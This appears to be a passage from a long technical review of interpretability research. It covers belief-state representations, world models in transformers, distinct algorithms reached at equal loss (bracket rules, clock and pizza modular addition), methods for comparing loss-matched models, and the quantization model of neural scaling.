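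Forty-five transformers with 4,051 parameters each were trained with a loss that, for one family of tokens, never included predicting the cause after both effects. They still predicted it far better than chance, although their divergence from the exact Bayesian answer was about ten times their overall average. Editing the internal quantity that tracked the evidence changed the predictions as Bayes' rule requires. Low training loss did not require any particular behaviour in these cases, so the models presumably generalized because they had learned a way of combining evidence that the different families of tokens shared.

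### From a small excess loss to accurate beliefs

The theory of belief states describes an ideal predictor, and trained models only approximate one. In both of their 2024 experiments, Shai and colleagues found that lower validation loss was correlated with more accurate recovery of the belief states from the activations. However, there seems to be no published general bound that guarantees a minimum recovery accuracy for a given excess loss.

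In Mess3, each next-token probability is 0.659 times a belief plus a constant, so one can solve for the beliefs implied by a model's predictions. These implied beliefs are 1/0.659 ≈ 1.52 times as far from the true beliefs as the predictions are from the true next-token distribution. If the average excess loss is ε, then by Pinsker's inequality the average total variation distance between the implied and true beliefs is at most 1.52√(ε/2). This bound is 0.15 for an excess loss of 0.02 nats and 0.015 for 0.0002 nats.

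The derivation fails for a process like the exclusive-or one, where different beliefs give the same next-token prediction. Considering longer continuations helps a little. The divergence between the true and predicted distributions over the next k tokens is kε on average, so a model with loss close to the floor must also predict longer continuations well. But a transformer can do this by rereading the text as each new token arrives. The bound then applies to what the whole network can compute from the context and doesn't determine what it stores at any one position.

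Decoding a quantity from a low-loss model's activations may not show that the model learned to represent it. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained 15 small transformers on HMMs with four hidden states, until each came within 0.02 nats of the ideal predictor's loss. The HMMs differed in how clearly the tokens revealed the hidden state. Linear probes, which are regressions that predict a quantity from activations, recovered the belief states with R² of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78, from the clearest HMMs to the least clear. But probes on untrained transformers did about as well, and so did probes given only the last four tokens. Recent tokens largely determine the belief state in such processes, and a transformer's activations contain information about those tokens even when its weights are random.

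Abdullah X replaced the activations at one position with activations from another sequence. Predictions changed more when the new activations came from a different inferred state than when they came from the same one. The difference was 0.227 nats of KL divergence in the clearest setting but only 0.002 in the least clear. Where tokens reveal little about the hidden state, tracking it may well lower the loss by less than the 0.02 nats of excess loss that the training allowed. A model could then ignore the state almost completely and still count as near-optimal.

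### Pretrained language models

All these networks were trained on the process they represent. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models form belief states about a process that they first encounter in the prompt. They gave six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 HMMs, most of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on the later positions recovered the belief states with R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled beliefs failed. In most of these HMMs the belief state contains more than the next-token distribution, and the probes recovered this additional information too.

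Balcells and colleagues then edited the part of the activations that the probes had identified. The models predicted about as well as before when the encoding of the correct belief was substituted, but much worse when the substitute was an unrelated belief. The models therefore used this part of their activations to make predictions.

The models did not use all the information in their activations. The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as an approximation that looks at only the last three to five letters. But a small map trained to predict the next letter directly from a layer's activations usually predicted better than the model's own output, so the network contained more information than the model's loss indicated. Across layers, the error of the map's predictions rose and fell with the error of the belief probes, though this is again a correlation.

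*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers cannot confirm candidate belief states in natural text, because its true hidden states are unknown. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) works around this by generating documents from a hidden variable with eight states. A linear readout from the best layer of a model trained on these documents recovered the belief state with an R² of 0.49. A control model that had seen the eight states equally often reached 0.41 on the same documents. Almost any model that has learned the states can identify the current one after enough text from it, so most of the first model's score is not evidence that it had learned how the states follow one another.

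Evidence that a network uses a representation also does not show how the network computes it. Shai and colleagues said in 2024 that they had not tested whether their transformers contained a circuit for Bayesian updating. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes an algorithm in which attention carries out a restricted form of this update, but other procedures could produce the same beliefs.

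### Good predictions and an incoherent map

In games and navigation, a past sequence of moves often determines the hidden state exactly. The belief state is then the state of the world, such as the position on a board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model which allows exactly the legal next tokens in every context also allows exactly the legal sequences. They also show that a model can come very close to meeting the next-token condition without encoding any information about the state.

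Their example is a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board. Yet on a board with 1,000 rows, it suggests a legal move in more than 99% of board states, because a column is illegal only when it is full. If players chose at random among the open columns, this model would have no excess loss until the first column filled up.

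Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections, with the origin and destination given at the start. The three datasets contained shortest paths, noisy shortest paths, and random walks. Their compression metric measures whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state, meaning the same intersection and destination. Their distinction metric measures whether it finds the continuations that are legal from one state but not from another.

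| Training data | Legal next turn | Intersection decoded | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, and no model was perfect. When the team reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one. The models also handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-path model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. Replacing 10% of turns reduced it to 6%. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models had not recovered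 the street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this for the random-walk model. They found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time, and probes predicted the next intersection for 89% of legal moves. The model also used this information. When they edited the activations to encode a different intersection next to the destination, the model chose the right move from the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 8% after edits that used random intersections.

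They trace the errors to how the model stores positions. Thousands of intersections share a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. On long routes far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for another can become stronger. The model may then choose a move that is legal at that other intersection instead of the current one. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the proportion of rides with only legal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, though compression remained far from perfect. In all 94 pairs of routes they examined that had failed the compression test, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection, so the incoherent map in the outputs did not imply that the model's internal map was incoherent.

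Beckmann and colleagues' reply does not show that the other models contain an accurate map. They could reliably decode only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17% in the noisy one. These models predicted legal turns on ordinary routes almost perfectly, but such routes rarely require an exact map. Chess models can fail in a similar way. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 of them against opponents that tried to steer the game towards illegal moves. For most of the models, at least one opponent succeeded almost every time.

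In a smaller random-walk model that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training, the activations first clustered by the legal moves at each intersection, and only later separated intersections within each cluster. Confusing two intersections with the same legal moves does little harm to the next prediction, so separating them reduces the loss only slightly, which may explain why that separation came later.

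A different training objective can strengthen that incentive. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, and reports better compression on the taxi data. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small models of the same size, and probes found the correct next intersection for 82% of moves with ordinary training and 95% with the added objective. On their test of long routes, the two models behaved almost identically, making only legal moves on 96.7% and 97.3% of rides respectively.

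## Different algorithms at the same loss

Two models with the same loss may compute their predictions in the same way, or in different ways that work equally well. It is easier to tell which is true when the possible computations are known in advance, but nobody has a list of them for natural text. The clearest evidence therefore comes from small tasks with a few known algorithms. In the first two tasks below, the input fully determines the correct answer, so the lowest possible loss is zero, and any algorithm that always gives the right answer can approach it.

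### Two rules for brackets

A string of brackets is properly nested if every bracket can be paired, with the opening bracket before the closing one, as in "(()())". Such a string always has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but equal numbers don't guarantee proper nesting. The string "())(()" has three of each, but its third bracket has nothing to close.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings as valid or invalid. Half of the million training strings were properly nested, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. No training string had equal numbers but improper nesting. A network could therefore learn to check only that the two totals are equal (counting), or also that no prefix of the string has more closing than opening brackets (nesting).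 Both rules give the same answer on every training string, so they have the same training loss. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reuses the task and describes both rules as reaching zero training loss.

Li and colleagues tested which rule each network had learned using 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting. A network that counts brackets accepts all of these strings, and one that checks nesting rejects them all. All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on new strings like those in training, but on the test strings most fell into two clusters, one for each rule. The study matched the networks on accuracy, not loss, so the clusters could still differ slightly in loss. Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, any such difference would reflect the networks' confidence, not which rule they follow.

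A small third cluster of networks, which the researchers had not expected, accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They cannot have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and the networks learned to suppress it only on strings like those in their training data. All the networks in this cluster had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

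Architecture influenced which rule a network learned but did not fully determine it. None of the one-layer networks learned to check nesting, but networks with two or three layers could learn either rule. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks with the same architecture on the original data, varying only the random seed and the order of the training strings. Most learned to count, and some learned to check nesting. Reweighting the training strings could influence the outcome.

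Li and colleagues also tried to predict which rule a network would follow by examining its attention on ordinary strings. They looked at how each attention head distributes its attention at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. Some heads reliably separated violations (positions where more brackets have closed than opened) from all other positions. Networks with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings.

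Only one kind of these heads appears to carry out the nesting check, according to an ablation that made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. After the ablation, networks whose heads always favoured violations became worse at rejecting improperly nested strings. In most of the networks, though, the heads favoured violations only if the string also ended on one, and otherwise favoured the remaining positions. These networks became better at rejecting the test strings after the ablation. Their heads were thus a good sign that a network followed the rule, even though they made it worse at doing so. On ordinary strings, the ablation reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so an experimenter who tested only on the training distribution would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered.

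Attention patterns may reveal little about a model's algorithm by themselves. In a theoretical analysis of a simplified two-layer transformer on a language of nested brackets, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) finds that, under minor conditions, optimal prediction requires only that the contributions of matching brackets balance each other. Many different attention patterns meet this requirement.

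Li and colleagues found a similar split in 79 small language models trained to turn English statements into questions. In the training examples, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The rules differ on sentences like "The dog that can bark will sleep", where the first rule produces "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" All the models learned the training examples perfectly, but they again fell into two clusters on sentences where the rules differ. Attention heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary predicted which rule a model would follow, but ablating them barely changed its behaviour.

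### Clock and pizza

The bracket rules disagree on some inputs, so a well-chosen test can distinguish them. But two algorithms for modular addition can give the same correct answer on every input. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, as when 10 o'clock plus 3 hours gives 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do this with the numbers 0 to 58.

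Many of the networks place the numbers around a circle, so each number corresponds to an angle. The clock algorithm adds the two inputs' angles using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which require multiplying a quantity from one input by a quantity from the other. An attention layer can do this multiplication.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 6 and 7, 2 and 11, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1. Their averages lie inside the circle, on the same line through the centre. If the circle has a radius of 1, they are 0.97, 0.71 and 0.26 from the centre. Every possible answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the average. Since the average may lie on either side of the centre, the network needs to compute something like an absolute value, which ordinary neurons do easily.

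The weakness of the pizza algorithm is pairs on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 lies exactly at the centre, and so does the average of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The formulas for the logits show the same problem. Let w be the angle between the positions of consecutive numbers on the circle. For inputs a and b, the logit of a candidate answer c is

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

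pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both algorithms give the correct answer the highest logit, but the pizza algorithm multiplies all the logits by a factor that shrinks them when a and b are far apart on the circle. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different orderings of the numbers, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

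Zhong and colleagues used these differences to identify the algorithm in each of two networks. Network A had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight, and network B had ordinary attention.

| Measurement | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the logits' sensitivity to the two inputs | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance of the correct logit | 0.17 | 0.85 |
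| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The first row measures whether a small change to the representation of a has the same effect on a logit as the same change to that of b. The effects should be the same in the pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the two representations, but generally not in the clock algorithm. Distance irrelevance is low when the logit of the correct answer depends mainly on a − b, as the pizza formula requires. When the researchers kept just one of network A's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8% and the errors occurred at particular values of a − b. With only that circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

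The two networks therefore differ in confidence even though they give the same answers. Zhong and colleagues required perfect accuracy but did not match the networks' losses. If the average losses were equal, the pizza network's loss would probably be higher on pairs far apart on its main circles and lower on others. Computing the loss separately for each value of a − b could reveal this difference, which would shrink as both losses approached zero.

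In further experiments, the researchers varied how much of the attention was learned rather than constant. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to use the pizza algorithm and those with mostly learned attention the clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The rest also solved the task, by methods the researchers did not analyse in detail.

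In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that clock and pizza are distinct algorithms. They examined two of the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each type. They grouped the neurons in the layer after attention by the circle they respond to, and studied the inputs to each group together. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the filled disc expected from the pizza algorithm. The neurons of the supposed clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

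In their theoretical argument, they use a simplified model of each neuron's input, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where the constants φ and ψ may differ between neurons. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the group's representation is a disc. If they vary independently, it is a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. A network without attention that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus. So the geometry can still vary between architectures that solve the same task.

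*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that clock and pizza networks share a more abstract scheme, despite what it calls their low-level differences. In both, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and the groups together single out one answer. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine its remainder after division by 15.

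These results weaken the claim that the two networks use entirely different algorithms. But any account of a shared algorithm still has to explain the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the logits and their sensitivity to the inputs. Whether two networks "compute in the same way" depends on how detailed the description is, so a comparison of networks with the same loss has to specify the level of detail in advance.

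### When a loss value points to a predictor

In some tasks, the loss does help identify what a network is doing. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Each training sequence came from one of K fixed chains with ten states each. A network can predict such a sequence in four obvious ways.

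| | From how often each state occurred | From which states followed which |
|---|---|---|
| Use the statistics of the sequence itself | 1-Gen | 2-Gen |
| Work out which training chain produced the sequence | 1-Mem | 2-Mem |

The "Gen" predictors generalize to sequences from new chains, while the "Mem" predictors rely on memorized training chains. The researchers could calculate the loss of all four, and during training the networks' loss repeatedly levelled off near one of these values. With few training chains, it levelled off near the loss of 1-Mem and then converged to that of 2-Mem. With many chains, it dropped abruptly to the loss of 2-Gen. With an intermediate number, it dropped to the loss of 2-Gen and later fell further towards that of 2-Mem, as the network memorized the chains.

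A plateau near a known value is good evidence here because there are only a few plausible predictors and their losses differ. But some other predictor could have the same loss as one of these. For example, a predictor could mix 2-Gen's predictions with a uniform guess over the ten states. As the weight on the uniform guess goes from 0 to 1, the loss moves continuously from 2-Gen's loss to log 10, or 2.303 nats. At some weight it equals 1-Gen's loss, although the mixture's predictions differ from 1-Gen's.

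Gibson and colleagues therefore compared the networks' outputs with all four predictors, using the KL divergence on sequences from training chains and new chains. The results mostly agreed with the plateaus. With many chains, however, early networks were close to both 1-Gen and 1-Mem, because both predictors were close to uniform guessing.

To identify the mechanisms, the researchers replaced the signals between components with their averages, one connection at a time, and measured how much the output changed. Networks that predicted like 2-Gen used an induction head, which averaged over all earlier occurrences of the current state. Those that predicted like 2-Mem turned each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, averaged these vectors over the sequence, and combined the average with the current state to make a prediction. Replacing this average with one from another chain's sequence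 made the network predict according to that chain.

Each of the four predictors thus corresponded to a different circuit in these networks, but this need not always be true. Gibson and colleagues found that, in a simplified model, the second kind of circuit can also produce the optimal 2-Gen predictions under some conditions. A transformer could therefore reach the same optimal loss with either of two circuits, and we could not tell from the loss which one it used.

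Which circuit formed also depended on how fast each could develop. At K = 94, near the boundary between memorization and generalization, some of 64 networks with different random seeds formed the induction head early, and others never formed it during training. When the researchers slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the architecture, generalization required about twice as many chains. They explain this as a competition in which the circuit that predicts better early on receives larger updates, and can win even if the other would eventually have reached a lower loss.

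### Equal loss and downstream results

Researchers have no short list of possible algorithms to compare for language models. They have mostly asked whether models with equal loss perform equally well on other texts and tasks.

The best evidence that they do comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. Brandfonbrener, Du and their colleagues had previously related losses on different data within a single architecture and training setup. The new study compared many setups, using over 6,000 checkpoints. For each checkpoint, the team measured the loss L₁ on one text collection and the loss L₂ on another collection or on a set of benchmark questions. The points from one setup followed a curve of the form

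L₂ ≈ K(L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data could reach on the two test sets, and K and κ are fitted constants. If two setups lie on the same curve, models with equal loss on the first test set will have nearly equal loss on the second.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from the same collection had a visible effect. Changing the architecture had little effect. A 417-million-parameter Llama transformer and a 420-million-parameter Mamba model, which is recurrent and has no attention, followed almost the same curve when trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. Model size, context length and optimizer settings made little or no difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that models trained on the same data to similar losses will perform similarly on downstream tasks, and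 they ask whether current architectures converge to similar solutions.

The results leave that question open. Benchmark performance here means the loss on the correct answer given the question, and the main comparisons average it over several benchmarks. This average can hide differences on particular tasks, as the average loss on text does. Predicting this loss also differs from predicting whether a model can do a task. On one science benchmark, Mamba's loss followed the curve well even though its accuracy never rose above chance. Most of the benchmarks also consist of short questions, so they would show little of Mamba's weakness at finding information in a document.

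Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) show in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models with equal loss can differ in ways that appear after further training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned each one by training it further on a particular task. The table gives the amount of weight decay that led to the lowest loss after pretraining and the amount that led to the best average results after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems.

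| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the model with the lowest pretraining loss did not do best after fine-tuning. In the last row, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss but improved the final results.

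The two studies are compatible. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested pretrained models without further training and found that optimizer settings, including weight decay, hardly changed the curve. Han and colleagues tested how well models learn something new, which depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. Suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v. It computes the same function with u = v = 1 as with u = 10 and v = 0.1, so its loss is the same on any data. But a small step of gradient descent changes the product uv in proportion to u² + v², which is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second. With the same learning rate, the network's output initially changes about fifty times as fast in the second case.

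Neither result settles whether the models use the same mechanisms. Networks with different algorithms can perform equally well on every benchmark researchers use, as the bracket networks did on ordinary strings, and networks that carry out the same steps can respond differently to fine-tuning because their weights differ in size. Han and colleagues also report that stronger weight decay made their models' representations easier to separate with linear classifiers and changed the attention matrices. These changes show that the models differ internally in some respects, but they do not identify what algorithm each model uses.

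### Information that the predictions do not express

Excess loss can come from information missing from the final representation, or from poor use of the information that is there by the unembedding matrix, or readout, which produces the logits. Two models with the same excess loss can differ in how much comes from each source.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found that the readout matters early in training. After 1,000 training steps, the open model Pythia-1B gives "is" a higher probability than "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers kept the model's final representation but replaced its readout with the one from the end of training, "are" became more likely. The early representation already encoded that the subject was plural, but the early readout did not yet use this to predict the correct verb.

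The reason is that the logit of a token is the product of two things that both change during training, the representation h and the token's row w in the readout. Between two checkpoints the logit changes by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

An improvement in the prediction can therefore come from the representation, the readout or both, and the logits alone don't show which. To separate them, He and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the relevant information, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, from the representation. They compared the probes' accuracy with how often the model gave the correct word the higher probability. As controls, they ran probes on the untrained model and on the prompt's tokens alone. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, the representations encoded the subject's number before the models' readouts expressed it.

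The team then trained small models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the predictions caught up with the representation sooner, but the final loss was almost the same. So models with the same final loss may have gone through different stages during training. The team trained each model only once, so it is unclear how much the timing would vary between random seeds.

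This also complicates comparisons between checkpoints with equal loss. If one setup's readout develops more slowly, its models may need better representations to reach the same loss early in training. A researcher who compared only predictions could then mistake a slowly developing readout for a missing mechanism.

### How to compare loss-matched models

None of these studies compared the circuits of models whose losses differed by no more than the variation between repeated runs. Their results suggest how to make that comparison.

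The first step is to measure how much the loss varies within one setup, by training the same model several times with different random seeds for the initial weights and data order, then testing every run on the same held-out text. If five runs have losses of 2.698, 2.699, 2.701, 2.703 and 2.704 nats per token, their standard deviation is about 0.0025 nats, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.0036 nats. A model from another setup with a loss of 2.703 would count as matched to these runs, but one with a loss of 2.720 would not. The test text must be large enough that sampling error does not hide differences of this size.

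Results on a particular task can also vary widely between runs of the same setup, as they did on Dahiya and Blondin's name task. So when we compare just one model from each of two setups, a large difference on one task is weak evidence that the setups produce different mechanisms.

Next, the researcher brings the second setup to the same loss, preferably by adjusting the model size or the amount of training data and then training to completion. Stopping one model early would take less compute, but the models would then also differ in their stage of training, and the readout may still be developing. Both setups should use the same training data and tokenizer. The second setup also needs several runs.

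The next step is to compare each pair of models token by token, averaging the absolute difference between their losses over the text. Taking absolute values keeps gains and deficits from cancelling. The baseline is the same average for pairs of runs from one setup. If the average difference is typically 0.20 nats within a setup and 0.21 between setups, the architecture hardly affects the losses on individual tokens. If it is 0.35 between setups, the two architectures lead to consistently different predictions, and breaking the difference down by kind of token can show where.

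Random relabelling tests whether such a difference could be due to chance. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. If the setup had no effect, the true division would produce the largest gap between groups in about 1 case in 126.

The loss uses only the probability of the token that occurred, so a researcher comparing models should also compare their full next-token distributions, for example by average KL divergence. Comparing logits adds information about unlikely tokens. Adding a constant to all the logits in a context does not change the probabilities, so the researcher should first subtract the mean logit in each context.

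The comparison should include inputs unlike the training data, chosen so that plausible algorithms would give different outputs. In the bracket task, Li and colleagues could not have used ordinary strings to distinguish counting from checking the nesting, however precisely they measured the loss. Such inputs are harder to find for language models, but the question-formation experiment shows how researchers can use a hypothesis about two rules to find them.

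Ablation can then test whether models with similar predictions depend on similar components. The order of the heads is arbitrary, so components should be selected by what they do rather than by their position. For example, one can find the heads in each model whose removal most increases the loss on repeated phrases, then compare how many there are, which layers they are in and how much the loss rises without them. Removing heads in groups is also useful, because other components may compensate when only one head is removed. As the bracket networks show, the effects should be measured on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones.

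The last and most laborious step is to trace the circuits and test them by intervention. If two models use the same algorithm, replacing the corresponding intermediate quantity should have the same effect in both. Gibson and colleagues' experiment is a good example of such an intervention. They replaced the averaged vector, and the network's predictions changed in the specific way that the proposed mechanism had implied. Here, too, the baseline is how much circuits differ between runs of the same setup.

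A few runs may not be enough for that baseline. Suppose each run of a setup has a 30% chance of learning one algorithm and a 70% chance of learning another, and both reach the same loss. The chance that three runs all learn the more common algorithm is 0.7³, or 34%, and the researcher might then wrongly take that algorithm to be characteristic of the setup. With ten runs, the chance falls to 2.8%.

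## Whether loss falls as separate mechanisms are learned

If networks learned in separate pieces, circuits would be easier to compare across runs, because any difference in loss would come from pieces that one network has and the other lacks. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks do learn this way, in pieces it calls quanta. Each quantum is an indivisible module that, for example, retrieves a fact or carries out an algorithm.

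### From quanta to a power law

The theory has three premises:

1. Predicting text requires many distinct quanta, and at any moment a network either has a given quantum or lacks it.
2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn them in order of usefulness. A larger network therefore has all the quanta of a smaller one, plus some more.
3. The frequencies with which the quanta help prediction follow a power law.

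If k is a quantum's place in the order, the third premise means that it helps on a fraction

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

of tokens. Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the fractions add up to 1. Michaud and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that each token depends on only one quantum and that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount, g, on its tokens. By the rule of frequency times gain, learning quantum k lowers the average loss by p_k × g. After a network has learned the first n quanta, its excess loss is what all the others would still save:

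excess loss = g(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ g / (αζ(α+1)) × n^−α.

The last step replaces the sum with the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−α/α. Other assumptions about the gains also lead to exact or approximate power laws.

If every quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/C quanta, so its excess loss falls as N^−α. Now suppose data is the limit instead, and a network learns a quantum only if at least τ training examples require it. About Dp_k of D examples require quantum k. The last quantum the network learns, quantum n, satisfies Dp_n = τ, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, doubling the parameters cuts the excess loss by 24%, and doubling the data cuts it by 18%. The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional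 to its frequency.

### How many quanta make 0.01 nats

Suppose two models' losses differ by 0.01 nats, and each quantum lowers the loss by 2 nats on the tokens it applies to. The number of additional quanta the better model has learned depends on α and on how many the weaker model already has, because later quanta apply to fewer tokens. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 on six Pythia models. With that value, the quantum after the first 1,000 lowers the average loss by 0.00009 nats, and the one after the first 10,000 lowers it by 0.000007. The table compares this α with 0.35, the value from the replication of the Chinchilla study.

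| Quanta in the weaker model | Further quanta in the stronger model (α = 0.083) | Further quanta in the stronger model (α = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 | 220 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 220,000 | 60 million |

If the theory is right, a model whose loss is 0.01 nats lower than another's has mechanisms the other lacks, but there could be a hundred of them or many millions. Two models with the same loss would have nearly the same mechanisms.

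Both conclusions depend on the strict order of learning. If networks can learn quanta out of order, a network could have the same loss without the 1,000th quantum if it had instead learned two from around rank 1,900, each about half as frequent.

### A task made of separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on a task they designed to satisfy its assumptions about the data. The input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and 100 task bits. Each control bit selects three task bits, and the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1. This gives 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. Until a network learns a subtask, it can only guess, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats on that subtask. Learning the most common subtask, which makes up about 35% of the inputs, lowers the average loss by 0.24 nats, while learning the rarest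 lowers it by only 0.00004.

The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order from the most frequent subtask to the least. The average loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, training examples and steps, though the results for network size were noisier than those for data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's initial weights may influence which subtasks it learns, in which case networks of the same size could have different quanta.

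The experiment shows that many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth power law, but it can't show whether natural text has this structure.

### The search for quanta in language models

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of the Pile. If each token depended on one quantum, its loss should drop at a single model size. Some tokens behaved this way, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. The team borrowed terms from genetics, calling the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic. They assume that many quanta each help a little with a polygenic token.

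This assumption saves the theory but makes it harder to test, because enough small steps can add up to approximately any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. The sudden drops could also be noise, since the researchers had only one model of each size.

They then used gradients to look for the quanta. The gradient of the loss on a token shows how a small change in each weight would change that loss. If a model uses the same module to predict two tokens, their gradients should be similar, at least for the weights in that module. The team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats and grouped those with similar gradients. Many groups made sense. One contained tokens that continued a sequence of numbers, even though the numbers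 differed. Most groups contained a single repeated token, though its contexts usually made it predictable for the same reason.

Group sizes should follow the same power law as the frequencies of the quanta. An exponent of 0.083 for model size implies a slope of −1.083 in a log-log plot of group size against rank. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Even an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both exponents in the table above, so the agreement is very weak evidence. High noise could also produce similar curves in a toy simulation of the clustering. The method treats every token as monogenic, which the team call "likely unrealistic", and it does not identify the mechanism behind a group.

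The exponent of 0.083 is uncertain because it comes from a power law for the whole loss, while the theory concerns the excess loss. For Pythia models, using one rather than the other changes the exponent considerably. The team also excluded a seventh, larger Pythia model that did not fit the curve.

### Order and discreteness

There is fairly good evidence that networks learn frequent things first. Barez and colleagues report that language models acquire words in an order that depends mainly on how common the words are. They also describe a study by Chang and colleagues (2024), who tracked the loss on a million held-out tokens through five training runs. The models learned frequent tokens and tokens in short, common contexts earlier.

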